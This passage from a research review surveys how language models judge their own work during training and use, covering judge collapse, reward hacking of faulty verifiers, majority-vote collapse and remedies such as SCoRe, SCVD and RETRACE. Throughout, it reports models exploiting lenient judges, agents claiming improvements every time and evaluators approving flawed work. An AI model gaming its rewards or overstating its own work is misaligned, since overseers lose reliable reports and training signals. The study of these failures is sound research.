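The training objective is the reward for answering plus a weighted reward for judging, minus a weighted penalty. The size of the penalty matters because a judge that rarely returns yes is no more useful than one that always does. Cutting the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the IFEval score from 74.8% to 75.6%. Adding the model's recent answers to the judging examples raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. Each gain amounts to only a few of the 541 prompts.

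| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model's own verdicts, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Verdicts of a fixed copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model's own verdicts, with the full remedy | 100 | 77.0% |
| Verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that checks the instructions exactly | 500 | 88.9% |

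The fixed copy started with the same judging ability but could not become more permissive. Training on its verdicts neither helped nor hurt, which suggests that changes in the judge caused most of the collapse.

The remedy produced a gain of 3.1 points over 100 steps, but the collapse was measured at step 400, so these results don't show whether the gain would last. The larger judge had already brought the model to 84.0% by step 200, so a developer with access to a better judge would have had little reason to use self-verification here. The remedy also needs labelled examples from outside the loop, so the model does not supply all of its own supervision.

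### A frozen judge can fail as well

Freezing the judge's weights prevents training from changing the judge, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the two effects in models that both generate and interpret images. The reward was the model's own judgment of whether each of its images matched the prompt. The judge either shared the weights being trained or kept its original weights. Three separately trained scorers provided an outside measure of quality.

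In all five runs with a frozen judge, the model's score for its own images rose while the outside score fell. Scores on GenEval, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the drop occurred without any change to the judge. The images still looked coherent but departed from the prompts. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

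Sharing weights with the generator made the judge worse. Chen and Pan had the judge rank a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training. Its AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.630 with shared weights and stayed at 0.812 when the judge was frozen. Preventing training from directly adjusting the judge to give higher scores did not protect it, because updates to the generator also changed the weights they shared.

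The frozen judge stayed accurate on the old images but became less accurate on the new ones. Its rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) with the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Retraining the judge on its own labels for recent images helped only briefly. Over five rounds, the best agreement reached after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

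A small number of outside scores helped much more. Chen and Pan let the judge change for the first 250 steps and then locked it. With no outside scores, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. When outside scorers replaced the judge on one image in 16, the score rose to 54.4. The full method, which also judged noisy versions of each image and chose which images to send to the outside scorers, reached 60.2. Training with a separate judge that scored every image reached 56.0. The decline without outside scores and the improvement with them both recurred in a second image model.

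Neither these models nor the ones that Dash and colleagues trained call tools. Agents should still face the risk that updating shared weights will change the judging, since the risk comes from the sharing and has now appeared with both text and images. An agent could also learn the blind spots of a frozen copy of itself. But the effects may differ greatly in size, and the use of noisy images has no obvious counterpart for a code patch.

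Agents also have evidence that these image models lacked, such as compiler output. Training an agent cannot change the compiler, which will still reject an invalid proof however lenient the agent's own judgments become. But an agent that chooses its own tests could learn to choose easier ones, and one that interprets the output could learn to overlook failures. The protection is strongest when a fixed program outside the agent's control gives the reward.

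Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested self-training with tool-using agents facing prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agents generated their own training runs, but a program judged which actions complied with a written policy. The share of cases in which the program intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8% for one model and from 37.3% to 10.2% for another. These figures measure compliance with the policy, not task completion.

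### Which errors training exploits

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a judge scores every attempt 0.2 too high, the error does little harm because the comparison stays the same. Scoring a worse attempt above a better one is more harmful because training can then reinforce the worse attempt.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested different reward errors on a task where they could compute the exact reward. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a policy had allowed or blocked an agent's action. The policy used ten features of the situation, such as the tool and the user's role, and a program could list every minimal set of features sufficient to determine the decision. The exact reward was high only if the explanation cited the features that mattered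 and left out the rest. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several faulty versions of it.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards (0.73 before) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 | The explanations improved |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.65 | The model cited more and more features |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.71 | Almost every attempt got full marks |
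| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.66 | Random errors weakened the signal |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.86 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.87 | No measurable harm |

The model most clearly exploited the verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Because this verifier ignored unnecessary features, the model could score well by citing nearly everything. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. At the end of one run, the verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.94, while their true score was 0.67. A verifier that rewarded the model for finding relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones led to the same behaviour.

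The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way, because nearly every attempt stated the decision correctly and got full marks. This left nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 steps. Park and Choi's agent would have the same problem if its claims were used as rewards in this kind of training. The agent claimed an improvement every time, so good and bad changes would receive the same reward.

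When the verifier randomly misread each feature 5% of the time, the true score still reached 0.82, but with a 30% error rate it ended at 0.64. The verifier with the missing rule often scored explanations too harshly but mostly ranked them correctly.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. Like a reversed AUROC, this measure is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for chance. They also measured whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. Together, the two measures predicted the harm fairly well in the first set of runs. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage.

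This is a bad sign for agents' verdicts on their own work, which are often too favourable and poor at ranking. If a judge gives higher scores to confident wording, for example, training on those scores would probably make the agent sound more confident. But scores that are too high on average do not by themselves show that training will go wrong. A developer would also need to know how well the judge ranks different attempts at the same task, and most of the agent studies measured ranking across different tasks.

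The size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with the exact reward, ignoring unnecessary features lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the first set of runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with other software and settings. The loss was more than two standard errors from zero in seven of those ten. All the verifiers were separate from the model being trained, so the experiment covers only the exploitation of a fixed judge. The language model that did no harm only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than judging whether a large patch works.

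### When self-reward helps, and for how long

A model can improve by training on rewards it generates itself. The best-studied example bases these rewards on agreement among the model's answers instead of a direct verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times without being given the correct answer. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model trains on these rewards, then repeats the process. The method can help as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer is.

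Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and on each it gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it gets the other 30 questions wrong every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

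Nearly half of the science answers that GPT-4.1 repeated consistently in Ding's experiments were wrong. Training on such votes would reinforce these confident mistakes along with the correct answers.

Rewarding a wrong majority answer can still improve a model, because most of the other wrong answers correctly get no reward. Improvement on one question may also help with others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning, but that methods of this kind succeed early and collapse later.

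The gains last for a varying number of steps. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training on majority votes ended in a sharp decline for all three of the small Qwen models tested on mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case with one of those models, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. By step 846, it answered "0" regardless of the question. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts gave the same final answer, so they all received full reward.

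*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to the way an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Reinforcing the original majority on each question separately would not lead the model to give the same answer to all of them. The paper finds that under some conditions the collapse gets worse with more training problems, which fits the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that small training sets prevent it. But *Collective Dynamics* also describes an opposite effect, in which learning on one problem helps with others and more data stops causing collapse, so a small training set is not always safer.

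A developer cannot tell when to stop training from agreement among a model's answers alone. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using competition mathematics problems. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, because the model was rewarded for agreeing even when it was wrong. Agreement reaches 100% even if every answer is "0", so the developer needs some problems with known answers to find when accuracy starts to fall.

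## What makes self-verification more reliable?

Rewarding a model for judging its own work favourably can make it more lenient. Training can teach a model to check its work better if the reward depends on whether each verdict matches a known answer, because being lenient then brings no extra reward. Developers have also assigned the checking to a separate agent, or changed what a checker must work out before it can approve the work.

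Most studies of these remedies measure how many more tasks the model gets right. That doesn't show whether the model has become better at checking, because when it does better work, a larger share of the work it approves will be correct even if its checking hasn't improved.

### Why copied corrections don't carry over

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training a model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by corrections barely teaches it to correct itself. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, then told it there might be an error and asked for a second answer, without giving it tools or outside feedback. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second. After the best form of imitation training, accuracy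 rose by only 1.8 points between the two answers.

Training the model on example corrections didn't teach it to correct its own answers reliably, for two reasons. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new answers. Second, the model learned to leave its answers almost unchanged, because on the training problems a good first answer left unchanged scores as well as a real correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning had this second problem too.

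Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, trains on the model's own fresh answers in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, so that

reward for the second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1 and spoiling a right one costs 2.

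The table gives the results as percentages of all problems. For the programming test, HumanEval, the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
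| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, revising an answer lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

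### Training a model to judge its answers

SCoRe rewards correct answers but does not specify how the model should check them. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made checking an explicit step by training small models to solve a mathematics problem, check their answer and try again until they judged it correct.

Ma and colleagues compared two kinds of check. A model can solve the problem again and compare the answers, or it can check the answer another way, such as by substituting it into the original equation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving caught 57% of wrong first answers and passed 91% of right ones, while the second kind of check caught 68% and passed 83%. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 2.1 with re-solving and 2.6 with the second kind. A pass from the second kind was also more informative for one of the other two models, but not for Qwen2-7B.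 They chose the second kind for training because re-solving tended to call answers correct, perhaps because the earlier solution influenced the second attempt.

Ma and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4%. Most of this increase probably has little to do with checking, because the same model reached 80.2% when they trained it on an equal number of long solutions written by another reasoning model. The reinforcement learning did increase the share of wrong answers that the model caught when it checked its work.

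Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge answers. A model answered each mathematics question eight times, and a program marked the answers against the known solution. The model then received a question with one of its answers, judged whether the answer was correct, and earned a reward if its verdict matched the program's mark. Half of the answers in each batch were correct, so a model that always said "correct" would have been right only half the time.

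The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy is the average over six sets of math problems. The verdicts in the last column are on another model's solutions, and random guessing would get 50% of them right.

| Model | Accuracy when trained to solve / to judge | Tokens per answer when trained to solve / to judge | Correct verdicts before training / when trained to solve / to judge |
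|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 | 45.6% / 46.0% / 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 | 59.8% / 55.2% / 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 | 64.5% / 68.8% / 69.5% |

On average, models trained to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they gave shorter answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment wastes less effort on checks that change nothing. They also conclude that training to solve problems does not improve judging, but their largest model is an exception. Its share of correct verdicts rose by 4.4 percentage points after training to solve and by 5.0 after training to judge. Training to judge also produced lower problem-solving scores than training to solve on some tests. On the 2025 AIME competition, for example, the 7B model scored 11.7%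 after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

After training, the 1.5B model's judgments helped it choose among its own answers. Adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one large problem set and 1.4 on another. The untrained model's judgments changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on those two sets and lowered it by 3.6 on a third.

None of the models in these three studies used tools. They judged short answers or small programs, whereas an agent in a terminal has to decide what to run and how to interpret the output.

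### Learning from a teacher that takes over

Luo and colleagues developed a training method for that harder case. It is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns from the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), avoids the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues had found by having the teacher demonstrate its checks on the student's own attempts:

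1. The student works on a terminal task until it has a complete candidate solution.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over in the same conversation and environment. An instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official grader marks the final result, and the researchers discard runs that fail.
4. They remove the instruction from the record, because the student will not have it in use.
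5. The student trains on the record. Its own part serves only as context, and it learns to reproduce only the teacher's part.

The student's candidate can be correct, in which case the teacher demonstrates how to confirm the work and stop.

The instruction in step 2 addresses several weaknesses of agents' checks. It requires the teacher to count only commands and their output as evidence, and to ignore earlier claims of success. The expected result of a test must not come from the code under test. When a check fails, the teacher must determine whether the work or the check is wrong before changing anything. Luo and colleagues did not compare SCVD with just giving the student this instruction, so part of the benefit might be available without training.

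This method was compared with the standard one, in which the teacher does the whole task and the student learns to copy the full run. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three test runs.

| Student | TerminalBench 2.1: before / copying / SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: before / copying / SCVD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 / 27.7 / 36.3 | 62.0 / 36.1 / 59.8 |
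| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 / 55.1 / 63.3 | 70.5 / 64.1 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 / 45.3 / 49.8 | 65.7 / 53.5 / 70.0 |

On the terminal tasks, SCVD gained 9.7 to 16.9 points over the untrained students and 4.5 to 8.6 over copying. For every student, SCVD's worst run beat copying's best run. But the runs are repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

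The training tasks were all terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified tests whether the skill transfers. Training students to copy whole runs lowered their scores there substantially, especially for the smallest student. SCVD lowered that student's score by 2.2 points and raised the other two students' scores by 2.2 and 4.3. The coding tasks also ran in a different scaffold, OpenHands, so some of the drop from copying whole runs may come from habits that suit the terminal scaffold but not OpenHands.

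### Where the gain from the teacher arises

To locate the gain on the terminal tasks, Luo and colleagues split final accuracy into three parts:

final accuracy = correct first candidates + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes.

SCVD increased wrong-to-right changes by 5.6, 9.7 and 8.6 points for the three trained students, while right-to-wrong changes stayed below 2% of runs. The table gives averages over the three students, and its first column is calculated from the other two columns.

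| | Correct first candidates | Net gain from later changes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 19.7 points | 37.1% |
| Copying whole runs | 18.7% | 24.0 points | 42.7% |
| SCVD | 22.8% | 27.0 points | 49.8% |

SCVD scored an average of 12.7 points higher than the untrained students. Changes after the first candidate accounted for 7.2 of those points, and better first candidates accounted for the other 5.5, although the students had trained only on what the teacher did after a first candidate. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may influence earlier decisions. But the teacher's repairs are also examples of good work on the task, so the students may simply have become better at terminal tasks.

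Better first candidates matter even more in the comparison with copying. They account for about 4.1 points of SCVD's 7.1-point advantage, and later changes account for the other 3.0, so the advantage does not come entirely from better self-verification. The split also doesn't establish whether the students caught a larger share of errors or repaired more of the ones they caught.

A further experiment varied which model wrote the first candidate. The teacher, GLM-5.2, always did the checking, and the student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained only on the checks. The student solved 33.3% of tasks after training on checks of its own candidates and 29.2% after training on checks of the teacher's. With candidates from the two larger Qwen models, it solved 31.5% and 31.8%, but those results varied by 4 or 5 points between test runs. The student's own candidates therefore look better than the teacher's, but there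 is only weak evidence that they must come from the student itself rather than a larger Qwen model.

### A separate evaluator

A developer who cannot retrain a model can have another agent check its work. In Song's experiment, a fresh context alone brought little benefit. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a more elaborate setup that Prithvi Rajasekaran of its Labs team used to build web applications with Claude. The post is one developer's account of a few projects and reports no detection or false alarm rates.

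Rajasekaran had found that Claude tended to praise its own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The new system divided the job among three agents. A planner expanded a request of a sentence or so into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator operated it in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one stage, a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. If the evaluator's score in any area fell below a set threshold, the generator received a list of faults and tried again.

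Using a separate evaluator did not remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Its testing was also superficial. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this for several rounds before the grading was reasonable. The post still concludes that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

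The main comparison used one request, for a program to create retro video games. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 produced an application that looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. Each system ran only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features built over ten stages, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the evaluator.

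With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had built the application. The evaluator was no longer necessary for tasks that the model could do reliably alone, but it still found faults in harder tasks. In a music program, it reported that users could not move clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button captured no sound. A user would notice either fault at once, while a reviewer reading the code might not. The evaluator may therefore have succeeded as much because of how it tested the work as because it was separate from the generator.

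### Hiding the task from the checker

A checker that knows what code is meant to do can misread wrong code as doing it. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by withholding the bug report from the checker at first. Its method, RETRACE, runs in three stages after an agent has written a patch.

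In the forward stage, the model is given the bug report and the agent's exploration of the code, but not the patch. It reconstructs the reasoning that led to the intended repair and the evidence for each step. In the backward stage, the model is given the patch and the work that produced it, but not the bug report or any explicit restatement of it. It then describes the problem the patch appears to solve. The last stage labels this description and the real bug report as the same, partly the same or different, and checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair. If something doesn't match, the model decides whether to revisit the reasoning, the code or both, and gives the agent a list of revisions.

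One agent returned a shop's top 10 customers when the user had asked for the top 10%. A model that reviews the code with the request in view might see sorted customers and the number 10 and approve it. If the model first describes the code without seeing the request, it would probably say that the code returns the ten customers who spent the most. The mismatch is then easier to notice when the model compares that description with the request, though it could still misread "top 10%" again.

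On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, RETRACE raised the number solved from 281 to 316 with GPT-5 mini and from 379 to 397 with MiniMax M2.5. Li and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, in which the model reviewed the patch against the bug report for up to three rounds with a similar budget. Self-Refine lowered the totals to 274 and 370, so extra review alone does not explain RETRACE's gains in this scaffold.

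In the OpenHands scaffold, ordinary review worked much better. On 120 of the tasks, chosen at random, GPT-5 mini solved 45 alone, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE. MiniMax M2.5 solved 75, 77 and 84, respectively. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so RETRACE's lead of four tasks with GPT-5 mini could easily be due to chance.

They also tested the stages separately on the same 120 tasks, using GPT-5 mini in the original scaffold. The agent solved 60 tasks on its own, 68 with either the forward or the backward stage alone, and 73 with the full method. The published overlap suggests that some of the difference is noise. The full method solved only 66 of the 74 tasks that at least one partial version had solved, along with 7 that neither had.

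Hiding the bug report is the most distinctive part of the method, but no experiment isolates its effect by testing a version in which the model reconstructs the problem in the same way with the report in view. The study also measures how many tasks were solved, but not how often the verdict "same" was correct. The method compares descriptions, so it needs a bug report that states the problem clearly. Ordinary reports are often much vaguer than those in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked.

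### Costs and shared weights

When all of these methods are in use, the same model that did the work also checks it or, in Anthropic's system, another agent that also runs on Claude does. SCVD needs a stronger model, but only during training.

| Remedy | Tasks tested | What does the checking in use | Reported cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Mathematics and short programs | The same weights | One extra answer per problem |
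| Training only to judge | Mathematics | The same weights | 24% to 74% fewer tokens per answer than after training to solve |
| SCVD | Terminal and coding tasks with tools | The same weights | 0.3% to 22.4% fewer tokens in total than before training |
| Separate evaluator | A few web applications | Another agent running on Claude | More than 20 times the cost of a single agent |
| RETRACE | Coding tasks with tools | The same model, without the bug report in one stage | $0.05 to $0.06 per task, compared with $0.07 without it |

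The SCVD figures cover tasks that each student could solve both before and after training. Total tokens fell because the agents took fewer turns and so reread their history less often, but they generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as before. Providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for input tokens. If a generated token costs five times as much, a run costs about the same as before for the 9B and 27B students and about a quarter more for the 35B student.

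It is surprising that RETRACE saves money, because it adds work after an agent has finished. Li and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter output and to caching, which makes repeated input cheaper. Caching could explain the saving for GPT-5 mini, which cost less even though it used more input tokens than before. It doesn't explain why MiniMax M2.5's input fell from 123,300 tokens per task to 78,000, so the two token counts may not cover the same work.

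The separate evaluator has the clearest extra cost. Reliable Data Engineering (2026), a site that summarised Anthropic's post, reports that the single-agent game cost $9 and the three-agent version cost $200. The music program took about four hours and cost $124. Much of that money went to building a larger application, so these totals overstate the cost of evaluation alone.

If a model misunderstands a requirement because it lacks some piece of knowledge, a copy with the same weights may lack it too, whatever instructions the copy gets for judging the work. None of these studies tested this problem directly. Li and colleagues point out that another model could do RETRACE's checking without any change to the method. Leni's spreadsheet experiment is the closest evidence on whether a different model would check better, but the outside checker's advantage there was too small to settle the question.
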